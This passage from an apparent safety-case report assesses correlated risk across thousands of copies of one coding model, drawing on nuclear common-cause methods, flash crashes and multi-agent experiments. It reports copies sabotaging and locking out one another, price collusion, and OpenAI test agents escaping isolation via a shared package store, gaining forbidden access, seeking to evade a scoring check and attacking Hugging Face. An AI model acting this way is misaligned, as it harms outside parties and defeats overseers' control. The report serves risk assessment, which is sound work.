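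Nuclear analysts mostly use models with a separate parameter for each possible number of joint failures. That works for four pumps, but 5,000 copies would need thousands of parameters. A more practical choice is to group failures by how many copies they affect, such as 1 to 50, 51 to 500 and more than 500, and estimate a rate for each group.

### Listing the causes and bounding their rates

A single β also doesn't show what the causes are. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a method that includes the causes of failure in estimates of common-cause risk. The coding company can do something similar by giving each cause its own rate.

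The calculation first needs to separate what Hauge and colleagues call root causes and coupling factors. A root cause starts the failure, and a coupling factor is a shared feature that lets the same failure happen in several components. If sand in a pipe makes two similar valves fail, the sand is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that the valves are similar and sit in the same pipe. For model copies, the shared weights are usually a coupling factor. They don't change from day to day, so something else has to set off the failure, such as a new instruction or an unusual date. The weights become a root cause only when somebody changes them.

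| Common cause | Example | How to estimate or bound its rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier switches to a version that misreads dates | Fix the version by contract, check it daily with standard test questions, and make a new safety case before any planned change |
| Standing instructions | A new line about tidying up leads copies to delete colleagues' unfinished work | Count the changes and test each one in hundreds of saved contexts |
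| Surrounding software | A bug drops the oldest instructions from long sessions | Use the share of past releases that engineers had to withdraw |
| Tools | A command that used to ask for confirmation now deletes files at once | Count tool updates and check the supplier's record of harmful changes |
| Updates | A rollout stops halfway and leaves copies with new instructions but old tools | Use the share of past rollouts that went wrong, whatever they contained |
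| Shared data | An outdated help page directs every copy to the wrong database | Log how many copies read each page in an hour, and multiply the number of new pages by the share with harmful errors |
| Dates | Copies mishandle the end of the financial year | List every date in the 90 days and run tests with the clock set to each |

For most rows, the risk over the deployment window is at most the number of times the cause arises multiplied by the chance that it does harm each time. Suppose the company changes its standing instructions 12 times in 90 days, and none of its last 150 changes made more than 50 copies fail. If the new changes are like the old ones, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of them will do so, which gives an upper bound of 24% for the window. To keep that bound within a limit of 1 in 10,000 for this cause, the company would need a record of about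 360,000 harmless changes.

Past records alone can't give such a low figure for anything that changes often. The company could reduce the number of changes or find a way to limit each one to 50 copies at first. Dates are easier because the company can test all 90, although a test in a limited set of contexts could still miss a failure.

Some shared failures should be calculated separately. Hauge and colleagues describe several emergency valves that closed too slowly during a fire. The valves took their hydraulic power from one unit, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in the lines. Hauge and colleagues recommend modelling such a shared unit as a component with its own failure rate. The coding company should treat its login service and test server the same way. Common-cause calculations also traditionally leave out failures that one component sets off in another, so the company has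 to separately assess failures that grow by feedback or spread between copies by other means.

### A risk measure for agents that share a model

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply similar reasoning to whole populations of AI agents. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, the US central bank, but they present this preliminary work as their own views. They borrow from the study of bank loans, where lending to many customers protects a bank against the bad luck of individual customers but not against a recession.

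In their basic model, the harm that agent *k* does in one episode is

*L*_*k* = *a*_*k* × *J* + *ξ*_*k*

*J* is a shock that reaches every agent, with size *M* with probability *s* and zero otherwise. *a*_*k* is how strongly the shock affects agent *k*, and it averages 1 across the population. *ξ*_*k* is agent *k*'s ordinary harm, which is independent of the other agents' and averages μ.

They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in a chosen share of the worst cases. If that share is *w*, and *s* is no larger than *w*, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches the following value as the population grows:

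*Ms*/*w* + μ

With *M* = 1, *s* = 3%, *w* = 5% and μ = 0.15, the average harm in the worst 5% of episodes is 0.75. The shock occurs in three-fifths of those episodes, so it adds 0.6 to the ordinary 0.15. The average harm across all episodes is only 0.18. In a simulation with up to 2,048 agents, the average for the worst 5% settled at 0.752. Without the shock, it would fall towards 0.15 as the number of agents grew.

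The measure can make a rare disaster look small if the episodes are short. For the coding company, with a β of 5% and episodes of one hour, the worst 5% of hours would average about three failures each. Nearly all of them would be ordinary bad hours, so the hour with 5,000 failures would barely raise the average. The company would do better to state the chance of exceeding 50 failures directly, as it already does in its claim.

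Nagaraj and Lee also consider harm that nobody can undo, such as the deletion of a live database. Suppose an agent does this kind of harm with probability *b* in normal conditions and *h* during a shock, and only a share *g* of the population is exposed to the shock. If each such act does one unit of harm, the expected shortfall approaches

*b* + *g*(*h* − *b*)(1 − *c*)*s*/*w*

where *c* is the strength of prevention, from 0 to 1. With *b* = 1%, *h* = 50%, everybody exposed, no prevention and the same *s* and *w* as before, this is about 0.30. Exposing only half the population reduces it to about 0.16, and so does prevention that works half the time. For coding agents, they suggest taking away permission to perform destructive operations, limiting which agents have it, or releasing updates in stages.

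Detection does not appear in the formula, and Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't reduce this part of the risk. This conclusion follows from their assumption that detection comes only after the harm is done, which is reasonable for one agent and one database. But 5,000 copies are unlikely to delete their databases in the same second. If an alarm after the first ten deletions stops the rest, it prevents most of the harm. How much harm detection can prevent depends on how quickly the failures follow one another.

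Nagaraj and Lee then let agents respond to one another. If each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own, the expected shortfall is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ), so a λ of 0.5 doubles it. They also consider agents that all run different models and have no common shock. If λ is 0.1 in calm conditions and 0.6 under stress, the expected shortfall is 0.29, compared with an average of 0.17. Using different models would therefore not remove all the shared risk if agents rely on one another more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee assume this change in λ and have not measured it, but they suggest an experiment that could.

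### When there may be no frequency to estimate

Nagaraj and Lee chose all their numbers for illustration. They say that estimating the real values is a largely unsolved problem, because an operator may have seen "zero or one fleet-wide events" in its history.

Pooling records from other companies helps less than the total operating time suggests. If 1,000 companies each run the same model for a month, they have 83 years of experience between them. But a supplier's update reaches all of them on the same day, so their records amount to only about one month of evidence on failures caused by updates. Nagaraj and Lee also warn that it's impossible to tell from total failure counts whether agents failed because of a hidden common cause or because one agent's failure caused another's. They recommend assuming severe values and checking how the conclusion changes. For the coding company, that would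 mean calculating its risk with a β of 50% as well as 5%.

Software faults also aren't random in the way valve wear is. Ariane 5's units would have failed on every flight along the same path. Before the launch, a probability could have described only how unsure engineers were that the fault existed. A β for model copies partly describes the same kind of uncertainty, so the company can't treat it as a constant that only needs more data to be estimated precisely.

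The risk from deliberate attacks is harder still to calculate, because an attacker chooses when the trigger arrives. Suppose a malicious message has one chance in 1,000 of making copies fail. An attacker who can try 10,000 different messages will almost certainly find one that works, and can then send it to every copy. Nagaraj and Lee show that the risk can rise with the size of the population when a larger population is more valuable to attack but no harder to attack. The company's past failure rate is weak evidence about this risk, since attackers may not have tried yet. For attacks, the company should assume that a working message exists and calculate how many copies it could reach within an hour.

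## Checking for runaway feedback in a shared environment: lessons from flash crashes

The beta factor covers outside causes that affect many copies at once. Copies that share an environment can also trigger one another's failures, because each copy's actions change what the others see and respond to. Financial markets provide some of the best evidence of this, because exchanges record every trade and researchers have studied two market failures, in 2007 and 2010, in detail.

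### How US share prices collapsed and recovered on 6 May 2010

Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the 2010 crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Share prices were already falling that day amid worries about European government debt. The crash began in E-minis, futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Traders' open offers to buy E-minis fell from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

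Two minutes later, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price, and it sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale at least as large, the company had traded manually and with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

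High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very quickly and avoid building up large holdings, probably bought the first contracts. From 2:41 through 2:44 they sold about 2,000 to reduce their holdings, but their back-and-forth trading brought their total to nearly 140,000. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. The price fell about 3% in those four minutes.

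By 2:45 the high-frequency firms were rapidly passing contracts to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders can still place, change or cancel orders during such a pause, but the exchange completes none of them. Some buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so the fall ended without anybody stopping the sale that had apparently started it.

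A second crisis then hit individual shares. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programs that paused when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data. The precaution was sensible for each firm, but so many firms withdrew that some sellers' orders were matched only with placeholder offers, at prices as low as one cent. The exchange's pause had stopped everyone's trades at once, whereas the firms' separate pauses removed buyers and left the sellers' orders in place. The exchanges and an industry regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

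### Why researchers still disagree about the cause

Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues had records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. In a 2011 version of their paper, they concluded that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse. In the later version, they emphasise that these firms traded in the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. Both can be true because, even on ordinary days, the firms tended to buy in the same second as the price rose and sell in the same second as it fell, which does little harm when there are plenty of other buyers. Tests of their programs earlier that week would have shown this behaviour without showing its effect in a crash.

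The firms that usually step in between buyers and sellers were also far too small to absorb the sale. Their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, and the fund wanted to sell 75,000.

US authorities later accused a different trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, who worked in Britain, of placing large sell orders that he never meant to complete. According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, the CFTC alleged that this activity "directly contributed" to the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) disagreed in *The Flash Crash*. According to FindKnowDo's summary of their paper, *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they used a simulation to show that a market becomes unstable when buyers are scarce, and judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders had caused the fall. Accounts of the fund's orders also differ. Nanex, a data company, argued that none were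 of the kind that trades immediately, while another study found that half were.

These accounts disagree mainly about what caused the initial disturbance. If specialists with a nearly complete record can't agree on that, a coding company is unlikely to predict every event that could disturb its 5,000 agents. It has a better chance of showing that the agents wouldn't greatly amplify a disturbance.

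### How similar funds lost money together in August 2007

The 2010 crash happened within minutes. Three years earlier, a group of hedge funds suffered a similar spiral over several days, mainly because they owned the same things. They used mathematical models to buy some shares and bet against others in roughly equal amounts, so that the effects of a general rise or fall in the market would cancel out. They lost heavily in the week of 6 August 2007, although the market moved little on the first two bad days. Some of the most consistently profitable funds lost between 5% and 30% that month.

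In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) suggest that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgages or other credit. Its trades pushed down the shares that similar funds owned and pushed up the ones they had bet against. Those funds then cut their positions to limit risk, which moved prices further in the same direction. The portfolios that overlapped most with the first fund's lost the most. When prices partly recovered on 10 August, funds that had already sold missed some of the gains.

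Each portfolio typically contained several hundred positions, which protects a fund against bad news about one company but not against other funds selling the same shares. Khandani and Lo think few people realised how many funds were following similar strategies. Staff at each fund had time to intervene, but reducing risk was reasonable given the information their own fund had.

In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of share trades to date the selling more precisely. They found signs that it began in July, with a short burst on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. From 8 August, firms that normally buy from hurried sellers seem to have reduced the money they put at risk, so buyers withdrew in this case too. The evidence is indirect, since funds don't publish their positions, and Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative.

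### A simple model of gain

Both events fit a model with one number, the gain *g*. Suppose one unit of action, such as the sale of one contract, provokes *g* further units from the rest of the group. Those provoke *g*² more, then *g*³, and so on. If *g* is below 1, the total is

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

This is the multiplier that Nagaraj and Lee apply to agents that add to one another's harm. A gain *g* of 0.95 multiplies the original action by 20. If *g* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit until something outside the model stops it, such as an exchange pausing trading. Small changes in *g* matter most when it is near 1. Raising *g* from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the total from 1.25 to 1.43 times the original action, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the total from 5 to 10 times.

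The mutual fund's 9% rule is an example of how *g* depends on what others do. If each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times, counting the first sale, it adds *m* to the trading volume and the program sells 0.09*m* more. To use illustrative values, *g* is 0.18 if *m* is 2, and 0.99 if other firms resell each contract until *m* is 11. In the second case, the program would speed up until it had nearly finished its sale, although its rule never changed.

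### How likeness raises the gain

Suppose the coding company's 5,000 agents all use one test server, and each extra test run adds 0.6 seconds to everybody's wait. A copy that has waited too long treats its run as lost and submits one duplicate. *g* is then the number of copies that submit a duplicate because the wait has grown by another 0.6 seconds. It depends on how much the copies differ in how long they wait before resubmitting.

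| How the copies' patience varies | *g* | Effect of one extra run |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over 100 minutes | 0.5 | 2 runs in total |
| Evenly spread over 60 minutes | 0.83 | 6 runs in total |
| Evenly spread over 10 minutes | 5 | Every copy soon submits a duplicate |
| Identical | 0 until the wait reaches the limit | At the limit, 5,000 duplicates at once |

In the last two cases, the duplicates add 50 minutes to the queue. The identical copies are the hardest to assess because a tester who keeps the wait just below their limit sees no feedback.

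The number of copies also affects *g*. If 100 copies used the same server and their wait limits were spread over 10 minutes, *g* would be 0.1 instead of 5. A small trial on a full-sized server could therefore look stable even if the full population would be unstable.

By default, copies of one model probably wait about the same length of time before retrying, whether the surrounding software sets one time limit for all of them or each copy decides for itself.

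### Why more capable agents can make a market less stable

Recent experiments have put language models into simulated markets. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) first gave seven models 64 market situations and split each response into a part that pushes the price towards the share's true value and a part that includes reactions to things like recent trends. The second part was correlated between models, so averaging over more agents can't remove it completely, just as the effective number of copies has a ceiling. In the experiment, about half of a single model's variance would remain however many agents took part.

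More capable models were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how alike they were. Ross and colleagues suggest that capable models may pick out the same features of a situation, or that training on human preferences may push them towards the same responses, but they didn't test either explanation. The 21 pairs they compared were all drawn from the same seven models, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent comparisons.

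They then simulated a market for one share, in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. As copies replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value, with the copies moving together toward it.

This changed when every copy received the same eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With no random traders left, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% of orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in the simulation, moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The misleading comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures how readily a model obeys text it reads. A better model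 might still make a market more accurate on most days but less accurate on a day when all the copies read the same false report.

### Which remedies reduced simultaneous selling

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated agents that invest for large numbers of clients. Each agent gets its opinions about shares from one of a few simulated language models, and automatic rules control its risk. Half the agents cut their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% of agents halve theirs after losing more than 15%. The agents follow formulas and don't run real language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions partly on measurements by Ross and colleagues.

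When one company supplies the model for about 80% of the agents, the agents' opinions are as diverse as those of about 2.0 independent investors, however many clients they serve. Spreading the agents over a very large number of suppliers would raise this number to only about 3.5, because the outputs of different models are also correlated.

For simultaneous selling, Kohli derives the same multiplier, 1/(1 − *g*), with

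*g* = α × π × ε × λ / *D*

Here α is the agents' share of the market, π is the share of their money that follows a selling rule, ε is how much they sell for each unit that the price falls, λ is how strongly sales move the price, and *D* is the depth of the market. If more agents adopt the same rule, π rises and so does the gain *g*. If buyers leave, *D* falls and *g* rises, so the gain can increase during a crash. The formula assumes that each further sale moves the price by the same amount. In the main simulation, each further sale moves the price less than the one before, which stops the selling from running away.

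Kohli found that when agents managed 5% of the market, their own trading caused a five-day fall of more than about 1.4% only 1% of the time. The remedies changed that 1.4% figure as follows:

| Remedy | Change in the size of the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model suppliers instead of one dominant one | About none |
| Random variation added to each agent's opinions | None to 12% larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
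| Giving agents different risk limits | 52% smaller |
| Capping the agents' total trading once it becomes heavy | 27% to 59% smaller, depending on the cap |
| Slower trades, different limits and a cap together | 63% smaller |

Changing suppliers didn't help because agents acting on their opinions mostly move money from one share to another. The large falls came from the risk rules, which made agents sell everything at once in response to the same market-wide figures. Varying the limits worked better for agents whose rules reacted to volatility, and trading more slowly worked better for those whose rules reacted to losses.

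The market's yearly volatility barely reflected the danger, rising only from 19.5% to 19.7% even when agents managed 15% of the market. But when Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, they deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. An operator who watches only average load or error rates could miss a similar problem.

The simulation is weaker evidence about feedback itself. Even when every agent followed the risk rules and every sale moved the price equally, the estimated gain reached only 0.06, which would enlarge a fall by about 6%. Most of the damage seems to have come from agents reacting to the same signal at once, and fairly little from their reactions to each other. The simulation is therefore partly an example of how a shared trigger could affect copies of a model.

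Nagaraj and Lee seem to reach the opposite conclusion about changing models. They advise operators of trading agents to use different models, separate the agents from one another or prevent the most harmful actions. But they are considering an attack on the shared model or its data, which an attacker could time for when the market is already under stress. When Kohli simulated false information reaching one supplier's agents, variety did help. The price fell by about 1.05% if the supplier had 80% of the agents, but by 0.19% if it had 10%. A second model therefore protects against a fault in the first, but not against a time limit or risk rule that agents on both models follow.

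Unlike Kohli's simulation, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses decisions from real language models. It feeds them into a simulated market to find how many agents it takes for their correlated decisions to cause a crash. It also tests the controls that market rules require. None of the academic trading systems it rated had implemented these controls.

### What happened when copies shared a queue, a market and a server

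Anthropic has observed feedback outside share trading, among copies of its own models. In one experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs. Asking more often is reasonable for one agent that keeps missing its turn, but it makes the queue worse for the others and gives them a reason to ask more often too. Anthropic suggests letting agents agree on a protocol in a shared forum, though this depends on them being willing to cooperate.

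In a pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, because strong competition can also push similar sellers to one price, so an assessor would need to compare the price with the cost. But the experiment suggests that blocking messages won't stop copies from coordinating if they can see the results of each other's actions in a shared environment.

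In the experiment closest to the coding company's work, Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours. In all the models it tested, copies soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage the others' work. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs and disguised harmful code as another copy's. Each defensive step gave the others a reason to respond, so this too was feedback with a high gain.

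Newer models were better at ending these conflicts. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one copy locked the others out or the conflict never ended, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In a typical truce, the copies recognised that their instructions conflicted, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. But some Mythos 5 copies locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, and might already have caused a serious failure by then. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a speed contest between the languages and the losers gave up their assigned task, so a truce may still leave users with something they didn't ask for.

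Conflict can also grow with the size of the group. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a game, the share of proposed code changes that were merged into the main version fell as the groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, most steeply with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files, so their results are little evidence that agents would avoid conflict when they have to edit the same files.

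### Checks for a population of copies

An assessor can start by listing everything that one copy can change and another can observe. For the coding company, this includes the test queue, disk space, repositories and the number of unfinished tasks. For each item, the assessor needs to know its capacity, how many copies use it and what they do when it runs short. Waiting is fairly safe, but deleting files to free up space or killing another copy's program could turn a shortage into the kind of serious failure that the company's claim limits to 50 an hour.

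The next check is for rules that depend on other copies' activity, like the fund's 9% rule. Some will be in the software around the model. For example, a program might start more copies whenever unfinished tasks pile up. If the tasks are late because the test server is full, the extra copies will make them later. The assessor should ask whether each such rule distinguishes real increases in demand from those the copies themselves have produced. Other rules are only habits of the model, so engineers have to find them by watching what copies do when a resource is short.

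Engineers can then measure the gain, *g*, directly by running two identical trials and adding a known number of test runs to one of them. If *a* is the number they added and *t* is the total increase, including those, then *g* = 1 − *a*/*t*. If they add 20 runs and the total rises by 30, *g* is about 0.33. They should repeat this at several loads, including some above the expected maximum, because identical copies may show no feedback until they all reach the same limit. A trial with 100 copies should use a server with a fiftieth of the normal capacity, so that the same percentage of extra runs lengthens the wait as much as it would at full scale. Each extra run then adds 30 seconds to the wait instead of 0.6.

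People can step in only if the copies react to each other slowly enough. Suppose each action triggers an average of 1.2 more (*g* = 1.2) and copies respond to each other every ten seconds. One action would lead to about 1,400 in total within five minutes, the time the company allows for a pause order to stop every copy. If the copies responded only once a minute, the total would be about ten. The company can slow reactions by making copies wait longer before each retry, and vary the waits so that the retries don't coincide.

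Finally, the assessor should ask what happens if all the copies stop at once. An instruction to stop work when something looks wrong is sensible for one copy, as the automatic pauses were for each trading firm. But if 5,000 copies follow it together, the ones that review code or install urgent security fixes will stop too, and others may leave files locked. The assessor should also check the restart. If all 5,000 copies resumed in the same second and each requested a test run, the last would wait about 50 minutes, and any copy with a shorter time limit would start submitting duplicates. The company can avoid this by restarting the copies in small groups, and it should practise the restart in the same drills that test the pause order.

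## Checking whether behaviour spreads from copy to copy

Copies that read one another's messages, notes or code can pass on ideas about what to do, including some that nobody at the company intended. The largest known case happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### How isolated agents came to share a message board

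OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes to run ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to have no contact with one another, but the sandboxes all used the same internal store of software packages, and some agents found they could leave notes there.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated on OpenAI's premises. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. The first agent to post asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

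Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to get private data out of Hugging Face's servers. After another agent confirmed the method on the board, participation in the attack rose rapidly from about 20% of the board's active agents to over 90% of 533. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The habit of leaving notes was already two months old. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what agents did and what OpenAI staff noticed.

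| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What staff noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, one agent left a note asking for a missing file, and others found such notes and added their own | OpenAI reports nothing |
| 26 May | Agents used information from the board to reach the internet | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run used the store to communicate and explore the network | Responders traced a security alert to the run and its message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
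| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the store crash | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, and took the store offline |
| 8–13 July | Agents built a new board and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no alert about the attack |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained wider access to OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to stop the test and connect it with the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July |

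OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. A separate part of a safety case covers whether a company can reliably catch such incidents in time.

On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh installation of the store, which erased every message. Testing resumed the next day, and by 8 July agents were communicating again. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had started a smaller one a few hours earlier. Erasing the messages removed what agents could learn from one another, but copies of the same model still tended to look for other agents when they were stuck.

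That tendency came partly from training. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that some agents generalised from this to using improvised channels, which training then rewarded. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A shared disposition therefore helped the agents create the board, which then let them influence one another.

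### Why agents joined the attack

No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

The agents had soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they concluded from the ExploitGym paper that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI used no such program, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. Instead, they spent much of the attack looking for information about the supposed check. The mistake spread both from the paper and through messages that repeated it.

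Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 of the attackers as they joined during the busiest hour, and label the reasons they gave. Each attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
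| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Few agents cited loyalty to the group as a reason for joining, but many acted on it elsewhere. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

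Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to take part. A third asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and complied when a fourth objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Agents could therefore discourage one another from taking part in the attack as well as encourage it, but they rarely discouraged it. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

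### What the incident can't show

The figure of over 90% covers only agents that were already using the board. Most of those had found it while looking for a way to cheat, so they were misbehaving before they read any messages. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that the messages may have persuaded them partly by justifying what they were already doing. Nobody showed the board to a comparison group of agents that hadn't gone looking for it, so the incident doesn't show how likely an ordinary copy is to join in after reading such a message, which the coding company would need to know.

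The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure the models' full abilities. The research model was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent. In later tests, adding the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products made attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely. OpenAI describes the incident as "an outlier scenario".

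That may be true of the attack's scale, but the conditions that led to it are fairly common. The coding company's agents will sometimes get a bug that nobody can fix in the way the task requires. They probably share a package store, and their developer may have trained them to collaborate. Anderson also cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. Those were also cybersecurity tests, so they aren't evidence about ordinary work, but they involve another developer's model.

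The outside investigation lasted six days, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do much of the reading. They found that the copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and they couldn't rule out that the copies had misled them.

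### A thousand agents choosing between two letters

A controlled experiment can separate conformity from agents' other reasons for choosing an option. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied groups of up to 1,000 agents that had no reason to prefer either of two options (*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, *Science Advances*, 2026; first version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, 2024).

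Each group consisted of copies of one model, and half the agents started with one option and half with the other. The program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' names and choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told it to agree with the others. The program repeated this until all the agents agreed or had made an average of about ten choices each.

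The options were meaningless letters because models have strong preferences between real words. For example, they mostly chose "yes" over "no" whatever the others had chosen. The program also swapped the letters at random to cancel any remaining preference.

Let *m* be the lead of one option, which is the number of agents supporting it minus the number supporting the other, divided by the size of the group. For nearly all of the ten models, the chance that an agent chose that option was close to

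*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

Here tanh is a function that rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and is unrelated to the beta factor. Suppose 60% of a group support one option, so that *m* is 0.2. If β is 0, the next agent picks at random. If β is 1, it joins the majority about 60% of the time, so the split stays about the same. If β is 3.5, it joins the majority about 80% of the time, so the majority grows.

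When the group is almost evenly divided, the lead among new choices is about β times the existing lead, so small leads shrink if β is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. For all the agents to agree within a reasonable time, β has to be at least about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

β usually fell as groups grew, which gave most models a maximum size for full agreement. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size in the experiment. More capable models generally agreed in larger groups. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so if the trend has continued, today's models could agree in much larger groups.

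These limits give little reassurance about safety, because a group can do harm without being unanimous. If β is 1.5, a large group never fully agrees, but about 93% of its members settle on the same side. Among 5,000 coding agents, that would be about 4,650.

Researchers also disagree about the reason for the limits. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that a model has difficulty detecting a slight majority in a long list, since it recognises a strong one at any length. But De Marzo and colleagues had found that models could count such lists about equally well at every length. If the difficulty is in detecting the majority, a dashboard that showed agents the totals might let much larger groups agree.

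Group size can also matter when the options have meaning. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) had agents settle on one of two words. In small groups, early luck often decided the result. As groups grew, the model's slight preference for one word had more effect, until every simulation ended with that word. Repeated trials with ten copies could therefore give mixed results even when 5,000 copies would always make the same choice.

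De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can cooperate on complex tasks. The agents had nothing to gain or lose, and no option was wrong. Majority-following also can't explain why participation in the attack on Hugging Face jumped when only about a fifth of the active agents were involved, since an agent that copied the majority would have stayed out. News that the method worked probably mattered more at first, and conformity may have helped draw in the rest.

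### When spread grows and when it dies out

Spread of this kind resembles an infection. Epidemiologists use *R* for the average number of further people each infected person infects. For copies of a model, *R* is the average number of further copies that each affected copy affects. If an affected copy reaches *k* others, and each of them adopts the behaviour and passes it on with probability *p*, then

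*R* = *k* × *p*

As Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues point out in *Mind Viruses* (2026), spread can therefore grow when each copy reaches more than 1/*p* others. The arithmetic is the same as for the gain in a shared environment, with copies in place of actions.

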